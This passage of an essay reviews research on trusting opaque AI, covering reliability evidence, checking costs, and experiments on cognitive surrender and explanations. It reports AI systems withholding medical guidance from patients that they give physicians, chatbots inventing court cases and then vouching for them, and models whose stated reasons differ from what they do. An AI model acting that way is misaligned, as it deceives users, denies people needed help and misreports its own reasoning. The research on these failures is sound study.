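- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether differently built models give the same result.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Earlier uses of the same methods show where they work.
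- **Expert knowledge.** This is weak evidence by itself, because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

Goldman's theory does not require a person to know that the process behind her belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and also want researchers to have reasons for trusting their checks. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might start by placing households at random. If the program that generates the random positions is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however sound the rest of the simulation is. The checks on that program need justification too, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

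Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to a wider range of algorithms. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* sets out what the theory requires of the people involved, including members of the public who have an interest in a system working properly. They cannot simply assume that the results are correct where an error could have serious moral or legal consequences. This is difficult for the tenant, who has seen no validation study and knows the chatbot only from a few earlier conversations. She has to rely on other people's evidence, as she does with doctors. Several bodies are writing standards for AI, but Ross leaves open how far anything like a working certification system exists.

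The theory works best in science. Doboszewski and Elder ask when astronomers may trust opaque machine learning to make images of black holes, and set four conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must track the biases their choices introduce. They must test the method on objects they have already studied by other means. To go beyond those objects, they need results that agree with those of independent methods. Where researchers meet the relevant conditions, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to demand an explanation of how the method works.

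They illustrate the danger with a model that Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained on simulated galaxies in 2022. It could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10 percent from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different family of simulations. The network's opacity made this failure hard to explain, but testing it on a second set of galaxies was enough to discover the problem.

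Humphreys worries instead that a facial-recognition program might identify nearly every suspect correctly but misidentify one person so badly that calling the program reliable seems wrong. A success rate reflects how often errors occur but not how serious they are. Reliabilists can accept this and keep their theory if they treat the seriousness of an error as a separate question from its frequency.

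### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that much proposed regulation would hold AI to a higher standard of transparency than is normal or necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard may well exist but is appropriate. Later findings about language models partly support both sides. People, like models, invent accounts of mental processes they cannot observe, so a rule that requires only a plausible reason from a loan officer but a full causal history from a program does seem to hold the program to a higher standard. But a loan officer who cites an applicant's income has committed herself to that reason to some extent, and the next applicant can hold her to it. A model's stated reason binds it less, because what it reports can differ from what it does, as happened with the Spanish passage. One model may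 also serve millions of people, so a hidden fault repeats far more often than one officer's prejudice.

Ross thinks both sides are wrong to compare AI with ordinary people, who are expected to give reasons that most people can understand. Nobody expects such reasons from a structural engineer. She argues that the better question is when and how far it is ethical to accept opacity. Comparing AI with specialists helps when a system does work that only specialists could otherwise do. It doesn't help much with hiring or lending, where people already expect human decision-makers to give reasons that applicants can follow.

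In a 2019 paper that Ross quotes at length, Robbins accepts opaque AI in neutral contexts but not in morally sensitive ones, such as sentencing, predictive policing, medical diagnosis and lending. A refused loan can change a couple's life, and somebody has to make sure that the decision was not made for an inappropriate reason, which nobody can do when the system is opaque.

Ross answers that unfairness is only one of the harms at stake. Forecasts of extreme weather and decisions about food supplies also affect people's welfare, and she thinks Robbins wrongly treats such areas as neutral because speed and accuracy obviously matter more there than transparency. They matter more for a moral reason, which is that people suffer when a forecast is late or wrong. Banning opaque systems would therefore cause harm too. Ross classes all these contexts as ethically significant, which in her scheme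 calls for scrutiny rather than a ban. This is a good reply to a blanket ban, but it does not answer Robbins's reason for wanting one. Tests on thousands of applications can show that a system disadvantages a group, but not whether an inappropriate factor decided one person's case.

Ross first asks whether a transparent process, human or machine, could do the task equally well, counting fairness as well as accuracy. The system must also be opaque because it can't be explained in the time available, rather than because someone is unwilling to pay for an explanation. Ross accepts that many current uses would fail these tests. She quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. Rudin had in mind models that find patterns in data, and researchers can often build interpretable versions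 of those. Nobody has an interpretable program that can discuss a lease as fluently as a chatbot, so the transparent alternative is usually a person or a document. The many tenants who can't afford a lawyer may not have that alternative.

Finally, Ross asks whether the benefits of success are greater than both the cost of failure and the cost of not doing the task. The test is awkward because the cost of not doing the task is largely the benefit people go without. It also leaves out the probability of failure, which evidence of reliability is supposed to provide.

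### Why generative models are harder to test

To estimate that probability, a tester needs a set of cases like those users will bring and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Astronomers who classify galaxies have both. In one project that Doboszewski and Elder mention, people classified about 20,000 galaxies by eye to train a program, which then classified some 700,000. The astronomers knew what kind of input the program would receive, and an expert could look at any galaxy and check its label.

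People ask chatbots for almost anything, and a single question can belong to several categories. The tenant's question is about law, about deposits, and about her city's rules, and it comes from someone who has already said what she believes. Suppose the model answers 95 percent of legal questions correctly, but only 60 percent of questions about local deposit rules from people who have stated an opinion (the figures are invented). Both figures apply to her question, and nothing about the model determines which one she should use. The narrower figure seems more informative, but hardly anyone will have measured it. Other requests, such as for a eulogy or a holiday plan, have no single right answer to score against.

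A model's answer can also depend on who asks. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses IatroBench, a test by Gringras of whether models withhold medical help that people need. In 22 scenarios, the same clinical facts came either from a patient or from someone who presented the case as a physician. The five models in this comparison gave the physician more complete guidance. A company that tested its model only on questions in doctors' language would therefore overestimate the help that patients get.

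The grading was also unreliable. A language model acting as judge found no harm from withheld help in 73 percent of the responses that a physician had rated harmful. Developers often use such judges because marking open-ended answers by hand is slow and expensive, so a published reliability figure may partly reflect the judge's errors.

A generative model may also do very well at one task and fail at a similar one, and Karnatak and colleagues point out that its user may not know when it has started to fail. A lawyer who handles tenancy disputes well can probably handle a slightly unusual one, or will say that she can't. Models are worse at this. Griot and colleagues found that models with high scores on standard medical questions did not reliably identify when none of the available answers was correct. This weakens the comparison with the espresso machine, since tomorrow's question may differ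 from today's in a way that the user can't see but that affects how well the model answers.

Specialised products reduce these problems but do not eliminate them. Magesh and colleagues evaluated three legal research tools that link their answers to legal sources, and found hallucinated responses to between 17 and 33 percent of queries, depending on the tool. Some answers cited cases that did not exist, and others cited real cases that did not support the claim. The second kind of error is harder to catch because the link works, so a lawyer has to read the case to find it. Newer versions may do better, but a lower average error rate would still leave a lawyer unsure whether a particular answer is correct.

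Ross suggests building several opaque models with different designs and different training data, and trusting them more when they converge. Doboszewski and Elder accept this too, if researchers can demonstrate that the models are independent. That would be hard to demonstrate for today's language models. The river metaphor that most of them produce reflects a shared habit rather than dozens of separate judgements, and they could agree on a mistake in the same way. The tenant would learn more from checking the official guidance on deposits than from asking two more chatbots.

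Experts also have a long track record, which AI lacks. Ross tentatively proposes measuring a model's history in epochs, the number of times it has gone through its training data, instead of in years, but this doesn't work. A profession's record is valuable because it shows whether bridges stood and patients recovered, and another pass through the training data adds no such outcomes. Companies also replace their models often, so part of any record belongs to a system nobody can use any more.

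A thermometer gives a number, while a chatbot writes sentences that look like testimony from someone who knows. People take fluency and confidence as signs of credibility, and in human speakers these signs are at least somewhat reliable. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 United States court case, two lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, with plausible names and quotations. When others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers tried to check by asking ChatGPT itself, which said that they did. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

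### Whether accuracy is enough

Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance by whether people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Karnatak and colleagues object that this measure cannot distinguish a user who examined the evidence from one who accepted a confident answer and was lucky. They propose three conditions for determining whether a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output.

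Karnatak and colleagues set three requirements and do not let strength in one make up for weakness in another. The first is epistemic humility. The system must show the limits of its competence in a form the user can act on, and must keep the warning when she presses for confirmation. ChatGPT did neither in the *Mata* case. The second is epistemic access, which means that she can tell, in practice, whether the evidence supports the claim, see why the system chose those sources, and challenge the result. A working link to an irrelevant case does not give her this access. The third is resistance to epistemic injustice, which means that the system does not discount people's knowledge, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

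Users also have to understand what a warning means. AVA-AI, a system for policy professionals, declined to answer 40 to 70 percent of the time when its library held about 50 reports, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports, the system declined less than 10 percent of the time, and users could take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

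These conditions are a higher standard than most patients apply to a doctor, whose evidence they can rarely inspect. That may be fair while chatbots lack anything like medical licensing. The conditions are also hard to apply, because Karnatak and colleagues do not say how much humility or access is enough, leaving that to case-by-case judgement. But they mostly concern the evidence for a claim and the limits of the system, and a developer could meet them without explaining what happens inside the network. Where companies cannot disclose a model's internals, the framework allows substitutes such as audits or summaries of the evidence, so even this demanding account of warranted reliance is compatible with accepting opacity.

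*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) goes further and argues that better accuracy can make a system less trustworthy. As a model improves, users infer from its average accuracy that the answer in front of them is right, so they check less and miss the remaining errors. If they cannot inspect the reasoning, they cannot tell which one answer in five hundred is wrong. For Li and colleagues, trust depends on being able to assess how an answer was reached as well as the answer itself. If they are right, evidence that a system is reliable is not enough to justify relying on it.

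The paradox in Li and colleagues' first point holds for modest improvements in accuracy but not for large ones, unless the few errors that remain are much more serious. Suppose a model is wrong 4 percent of the time, and its users check every answer and catch 70 percent of the errors. The errors they miss amount to 1.2 percent of all answers. Now suppose the model improves and they stop checking. If it is still wrong 2 percent of the time, they are worse off than before. If it is wrong 0.2 percent of the time, they miss only a sixth as many errors as they used to. Li and colleagues do not measure how much people actually reduce their checking, which is a question for experiments on overreliance.

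The point about reasoning is harder to assess. Visible reasoning would help a user who can follow it and find the mistake. But current models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer, and a user who finds it convincing may be more confident without being any safer.

### When a check is worth its cost

Since nobody can check everything, users need some way to decide which answers to check. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss if the error goes unnoticed, and c the cost of the check. On average, a check saves p × d × L, so it pays when

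p × d × L > c

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a traveller asks a chatbot whether she can get a refund if she cancels a booking. Such answers are wrong 4 percent of the time (p = 0.04). Reading the fare rules herself would take $20 worth of her time, and they are confusing enough that she would spot an error only 70 percent of the time (d = 0.7). If the booking is a family holiday and a wrong answer would cost her $2,000, checking saves 0.04 × 0.7 × 2,000 = $56 on average, so she should read the rules. If it is a $50 coach ticket, checking saves only $1.40 on average, so she shouldn't, even though the chatbot is just as opaque.

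She doesn't need to know p exactly, so the difficulty of measuring it matters less. For the holiday, checking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above about 1.4 percent, and for the coach ticket, only if it is above 57 percent. Rough evidence of reliability is enough for both decisions. Precision matters for cases in between, such as a $700 booking, where checking is worthwhile only if p is above 4.1 percent. With the same d and c and an error rate of 17 percent, the lowest that Magesh and colleagues found in legal tools, checking would be worthwhile for any loss above about $168.

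In this calculation, an explanation helps only if it raises d or lowers c. If the chatbot links to the paragraph of the fare rules that covers her ticket, reading it might cost her $5 instead of $20, and checking would be worthwhile for any potential loss above about $179 instead of $714. A full account of which features in the network produced the answer would change neither d nor c for her. A persuasive but mistaken explanation could lower d. If it led her to misread the rules, so that d fell to 0.2, the check on the holiday would save only $16, less than its $20 cost. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT about the cases it had invented used a check that took almost no effort, but its d was close to zero.

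The formula leaves out the chance that a check makes her reject a correct answer, and L has to include losses to other people if she is deciding for them. It also assumes that she will use the answer whether or not she checks it. If no worthwhile check exists for the holiday booking, the average loss from relying on the chatbot is 0.04 × $2,000 = $80, and she may do better to ignore its answer and phone the airline.

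## How accepting opacity differs from deferring judgement, and how one leads to the other

The traveller who doesn't check the refund rules for a $50 coach ticket accepts the chatbot's opacity and also defers judgement, because she lets its answer settle whether she can get her money back. If she reads the rules for her $2,000 holiday, she still can't see how the chatbot reached its answer, but she judges the answer herself.

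Opacity concerns what a user can know about how an output came about, and deference concerns what she does with the output. Either can occur without the other:

| | The user judges the output | The user defers to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque process | An editor compares a machine translation with the original, sentence by sentence | An editor who can't read the original prints the translation as it arrives |
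| Transparent process | A housing clerk scores an applicant under a published rule, notices that the total ignores a recent eviction, and queries it | A housing clerk adds up the points under the same rule and sends the letter without a thought |

Publishing the rule did not make the second clerk think about it, and the first editor can judge each sentence without knowing how the software works.

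Opacity prevents a person from judging an output by looking for mistakes in the steps that produced it. She has to compare the result with something else, such as a source text, the fare rules or her own knowledge. If she has nothing to compare it with, she can only defer or leave the output unused. So although opacity doesn't amount to deference, it makes deference more likely wherever other checks are scarce or difficult.

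### Deference by choice and by default

The editor who can't read the original may have good reasons for printing the translation. Perhaps a bilingual colleague tested the software on two hundred product descriptions, and the editor then decided to print descriptions unchecked and send contracts to a human translator. She defers to the software on every description, but she chose to do so based on evidence, for one kind of text, and she knows what would make her stop. Another editor might print the same translations because the first few read smoothly and nobody complained. The two editors act the same way until the software changes or someone submits a contract.

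Psychologists use a related term, cognitive offloading, for deliberately giving a defined task to a tool while remaining responsible for judging the result, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast this with cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They build on the division of thought into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, and add AI as an external System 3. People who offload still use System 2 to work with what the AI supplies, while those who surrender use it little or not at all.

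Surrender in this sense can still be sensible. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal, but they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave makes this lack of awareness part of the definition, saying that "the person adopts that decision as their own without recognizing the transfer has occurred". The traveller surrendered by the first definition, because she gave the coach ticket answer minimal scrutiny, but not by the second if she knew that she was taking the chatbot's word and thought $50 wasn't worth the trouble.

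*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses deference and offloading as near synonyms and asks whether the user stays within what the system has demonstrated it can do. This criterion fits the editor with the two hundred tested descriptions better than either definition of surrender, because it takes account of her grounds for relying on the system. Her reliance would not qualify as appropriate under the usual test, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also adopts, because she can't tell the good translations from the bad. She will sometimes print a bad translation, and researchers would count each one as overreliance. She has accepted those errors so that she doesn't have to hire a translator for everything.

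### How checking gives way to trust

In *On Working with Wizards*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing in September 2025, the business school professor Ethan Mollick describes receiving finished work from a process he had no part in. He gave Google's NotebookLM his book and about 140 of his posts and asked for a video on what had happened in AI since he wrote the book. He doesn't know how the program chose its points or its slides. He went through the video several times, checked all the facts, and found no substantive errors.

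He also asked GPT-5 Pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to criticise the methods of his first major academic paper. In under ten minutes it reported a small error involving numbers in two tables, which neither he nor the paper's reviewers had noticed. He confirmed the error, but could not tell how the model had found it or whether it had done the other analyses it described.

Up to this point Mollick accepted opacity and judged the results himself. He then began taking all sorts of questions to GPT-5 Pro, such as whether census data showed a decline in firms' use of AI: "Just ask GPT-5 Pro and get the right answer. I think." He adds that he hasn't found an error yet, but that there may still be some. His confidence comes partly from outputs he was expert enough to check, and he is extending it to questions whose answers he may not be expert enough to check.

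Mollick sees the risk and recommends what he calls provisional trust, in which the user asks whether an output is useful enough for the purpose rather than whether it is completely correct. This is chosen deference, which is reasonable if the user has some idea of how often such outputs are wrong. Mollick thinks this error rate gets harder to know as the systems improve. Someone who uses a faulty spreadsheet may never discover the fault, unlike a driver whose satnav leads to a dead end.

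His account includes most of the steps that take a user from judging to deferring. The AI gives a fluent answer before she has worked out her own, checking the AI's answer takes effort, and its earlier answers have turned out well. Having an answer may also make her more confident in it. Experiments published in 2026 support some of these steps better than others.

### Three experiments with planted errors

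Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments, with predictions and analyses recorded in advance, which collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 participants. Participants attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions are worded so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10.

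Participants with access to AI could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked and then type any answer they chose. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on randomly selected puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest. It gave a short explanation and sounded confident either way.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. The paper's abstract gives these differences as +25 and −15 percentage points, although the second is 14.3 in this experiment. Participants with the chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time.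 Their confidence in their answers averaged 77.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for people working alone, and it did not fall reliably for those who had received more wrong advice.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9 percent without the timer and 32.6 percent with it. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the timer lowered accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 percent when the chatbot was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Hurried people with a correct chatbot therefore did much better than unhurried people working alone. The timer did not make people reliably worse at telling good advice from bad.

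In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more suspicious. But among regular users of the chatbot, those with money and feedback still answered correctly only 40.6 percent of the time when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 84.8 percent when it was right.

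Across the experiments, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong advice. People who did well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to follow it.

### Whether following the chatbot was unreasonable

When a participant consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, Shaw and Nave count the case as surrender if she gave the same answer, and as offloading if she rejected it and got the puzzle right. Of these cases, 73.2 percent were surrender and 19.7 percent were offloading. In the remaining 7.1 percent, the participant rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. The method records people's answers but not how they reached them, so someone who arrived at 10 cents on the bat-and-ball puzzle before seeing the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered.

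The planted errors were the same mistakes that people tend to make on these puzzles, and over half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people opened it, the 14.3-point drop in the first experiment means that participants lost a right answer in about 27 of every 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot. They followed the wrong advice in about 80 of those 100, so in roughly half of all such consultations they took bad advice on a puzzle they would have got wrong anyway. Losing 27 right answers is still serious, but it implies that people gave up less judgement than the 80 percent figure suggests.

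The confidence result is also smaller when compared with people working alone, whose confidence already exceeded their accuracy by about 20 points. For people with the chatbot, the gap was about 26 points.

Participants may have had no reason to doubt the chatbot. People who use ChatGPT have usually found it good at short arithmetic puzzles, and in the first two experiments nobody told participants when it was wrong. The philosopher Neil Levy uses the example of a detective who follows misleading evidence to the wrong culprit to show that someone can be wrong without being irrational. In *What does the CRT measure?* (2022), written before these experiments, Levy argues that even ordinary failures on the test can be rational. In his view, the wording of a question works as an implicit recommendation of the tempting answer, and some people do badly because they are more disposed to accept what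 others tell them. If he is right, Shaw and Nave's participants received the same bad advice from both the question and the chatbot.

However, anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem in a few seconds. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. Trusting a usually reliable source is easiest to defend when checking takes a lot of effort, and here it took almost none. But most participants also had nothing to lose by being wrong, and checking was more common among those in the third experiment who had money at stake and learned their results. People who save their effort for when it matters would behave in roughly this way, which suggests that some of what Shaw and Nave call surrender was a choice.

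None of the three experiments varied how opaque the chatbot was, so they don't show that people defer to a chatbot because its workings are hidden. The chatbot explained each answer, and the explanation of a wrong answer contained a mistake that an attentive reader could find. The experiments therefore show that people defer to a chatbot even when they could judge its output directly.

Shaw and Nave recognise that puzzles in a controlled setting may not represent everyday decisions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used a different task to measure whether people still admit ignorance, which the puzzles could not measure. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline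 to answer. The researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent of the time. When the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking, as summaries now do in search engines, the rates were 35 percent without AI and 1 percent with it. When no money was at stake, people with AI were right 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

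Wrong first guesses that people would have made anyway do not easily explain two of these results. The AI group gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some people must have dropped an answer that they knew or could have reached. And when the researchers paid 10 cents for a right answer and took 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder at every question, people with AI still declined to answer only 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for people without it. Based on that experiment's averages, someone with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

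Whether delegating to a tool is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe about it. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore can't conclude, from the tool's unreliability alone, that the collapse in "I don't know" answers wasn't sensible delegation. When they tried the questions on three leading models, all three failed the hardest one but were often right about the others. A participant used to such models had some reason to expect a correct answer about a football shirt. The data do show how easily people can move from accepting opacity to deferring judgement, because participants with a plausible answer in front of them almost stopped asking whether they knew enough to reply.

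### Whether a good record makes people less careful

The evidence that people relax after a run of good answers, as Mollick did, is mixed. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, with an AI assistant that argued for a position the researchers had assigned to it. The assistant built up a good or bad record in the first four conversations, and the researchers measured whether it could still change the participant's mind in the fifth.

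When participants never learned the correct answers, the assistant's record of right and wrong answers made no clear difference to how often it persuaded them. In one experiment, the final questions were ones that participants felt unsure about. An assistant that had been right four times persuaded 90 percent of those who disagreed with it, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 89 percent. In the next experiment, the final question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, it persuaded participants 38 percent of the time after a perfect record and 48 percent of the time after a completely bad one, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback after each conversation, it persuaded them 67 percent of the time after a perfect record and 21 percent after a bad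 one.

Jones and colleagues found that trust mostly started high and fell only when participants learned that the assistant had been wrong. They had expected the usual pattern, in which trust starts low and grows. The best evidence for that pattern comes from their fourth experiment. The assistant's success rate went from 83 percent in the first conversation to 90 percent after a good record, which was not a reliable increase. But the assistant had argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last ones, and true claims were easier to argue. A fairer but unplanned comparison showed a rise from 74 to 90 percent. Human advisers in the same experiment gained almost nothing from a good record.

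So a few early successes may make users somewhat less vigilant, but many users are not very vigilant to begin with. The conversations lasted at most five minutes each, and months of use could have a larger effect. An important difference is that Mollick checked the early outputs himself, which gave him the feedback these participants lacked.

The same experiments give some support to the idea that a fluent answer is harder to resist. A conversation changed people's minds 42 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that only stated an answer. The conversations also contained arguments, so fluency alone may not explain the difference. Shaw and Nave believe that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative, but they did not vary how fluent or confident the chatbot was. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes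 that they also did not test whether human-like cues cause surrender.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which made people more careful. The other two studies suggest that feedback did more. Money without feedback raised accuracy among Marcoccia and colleagues' AI users by only 5 to 7 percentage points, whereas feedback without a reward for accuracy cut the success rate of Jones and colleagues' unhelpful assistant from 48 to 21 percent. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison. But if feedback does matter more, people are unlikely to become more careful in everyday use, because someone who asks a chatbot about a lease or a symptom seldom learns promptly whether the answer was right.

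### What happens to judgement at work

People who use AI at work have more at stake than someone solving a puzzle, and they usually know the subject. In *Cognitive Surrender*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) thinks that engineers still cross from offloading into surrender on most days, usually without noticing. He describes surrender as the point where the AI's output has become the engineer's own and nothing seems left to check. This is one engineer's impression, though it comes from a field where tests catch many errors automatically.

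Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, and workers who were more confident in their own ability reported more. This fits the laboratory finding that people who trust AI more follow its errors more often. But the survey relies on workers' memory of their own thinking, and it can't show which causes which. A worker may check less because she trusts the system, or she may give it only tasks that need little checking, which would be chosen deference.

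It also can't show whether the workers lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) address that question more directly in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the system, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards.

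That system marks suspicious areas on a video image and generates no text or advice, so the result doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. The study was also observational, so something else may have changed at the centres, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Shaw and Nave cite it as evidence that repeated deference erodes skill, but the comparison doesn't show how often the doctors deferred. They may have searched the screen less actively once they were used to having a program search it with them.

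*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised test with a generative model, though on schoolwork and over a much shorter time. In its second experiment, 349 people worked on eleven fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then three more without it, while a control group of 318 worked on all fourteen without the assistant. People who had used the assistant did worse on the last three problems and were quicker to give up. The control group also had a sidebar, with worked examples, that disappeared at the same point, so the change of screen doesn't explain the result. The experiment can't show whether the loss lasts, because it tested people on only three fraction problems a few minutes later.

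*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a longer-term decline in what students retain from studying mathematics. It argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines did not have the same effect because they took over a narrow step and left the reasoning to the student, whereas a chatbot can do all of the work. This explanation is plausible, but the paper infers surrender from patterns across a population, without observing students as they decide what to hand over.

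If skill does fade with disuse, a choice to defer becomes hard to reverse. Mollick says of his own work that each task he hands over is a lost chance to build the judgement he needs to evaluate the result. People who are out of practice take longer to check and find fewer errors, so by the earlier calculation checking is worth doing less often, and they get even less practice. An editor who once compared every translation with the original could lose the ability to do it well, although the software is no more opaque than it was when she started.

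## Which explanations and safeguards help users catch wrong outputs

An editor who no longer routinely compares translations with originals might still catch mistakes if the software explained its choices. Much research on explainable AI started from the hope that people who can see the reasons for a recommendation will accept good recommendations and reject bad ones.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested on three datasets whether explanations help people who are advised by an AI about as accurate as they are. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't add to that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved results, but only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. There, anything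 that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores, so the improvement doesn't show that the explanations helped them judge its recommendations.

Explanations in that literature were typically highlighted regions of an image or scores for how much each input mattered. A chatbot explains its answers in fluent paragraphs, usually without being asked, and may add links or show some of its reasoning. Several recent experiments have measured the effects of each.

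### Explanations, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. Each question came with a reply from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. Some replies gave only an answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three clickable links, or both.

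| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation or links, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the questions were chosen to be misleading. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both, as in the older research. Adding links raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so links helped people tell the two apart.

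Links had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37.0 percent of the time if they clicked a link and 24.2 percent of the time if they had links but didn't click. More careful participants may have clicked more, so the links may have helped less than this difference suggests. The links also led to real, mostly accurate pages. Links that don't support the claim, like some citations in legal research tools, would help less.

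Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot said that Brazil has more than two thirds of the continent's people, then put its population at about 213 million out of 430 million, roughly half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in the chatbot's text and did not plant them, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

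Whether links work better with or without an explanation depends on how often the chatbot is right. Let a be the share of its answers that are right, R the rate at which users accept right answers, and W the rate at which they accept wrong ones. On a question with two possible answers, the user's chance of being right is

a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

Theta was right 50 percent of the time, and participants scored an average of 52.6 percent with links alone and 51.5 percent with links and an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time, they would average 69.2 percent with links alone and 74.2 percent with both. Adding the explanation would raise scores once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 57 percent, because it would then lead people to accept more extra right answers than extra wrong ones.

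These projections are rough, because people would probably trust a better chatbot more. But they show that people can lose accuracy by rejecting right answers, which is easy to miss in studies of overreliance. Someone who accepted everything from the 90 percent chatbot would score 90 percent. Participants with both links and an explanation would lose 18 points by rejecting right answers and 8 by accepting wrong ones.

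### Showing the reasoning

A model's reasoning trace is another kind of explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether it helps people who can't check the answer themselves. The problems, in mathematics, physics and chemistry, came from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but could rarely solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

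The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display. A fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, which another model had written afterwards. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
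|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The last column is a simple measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who guessed or accepted everything would score zero.

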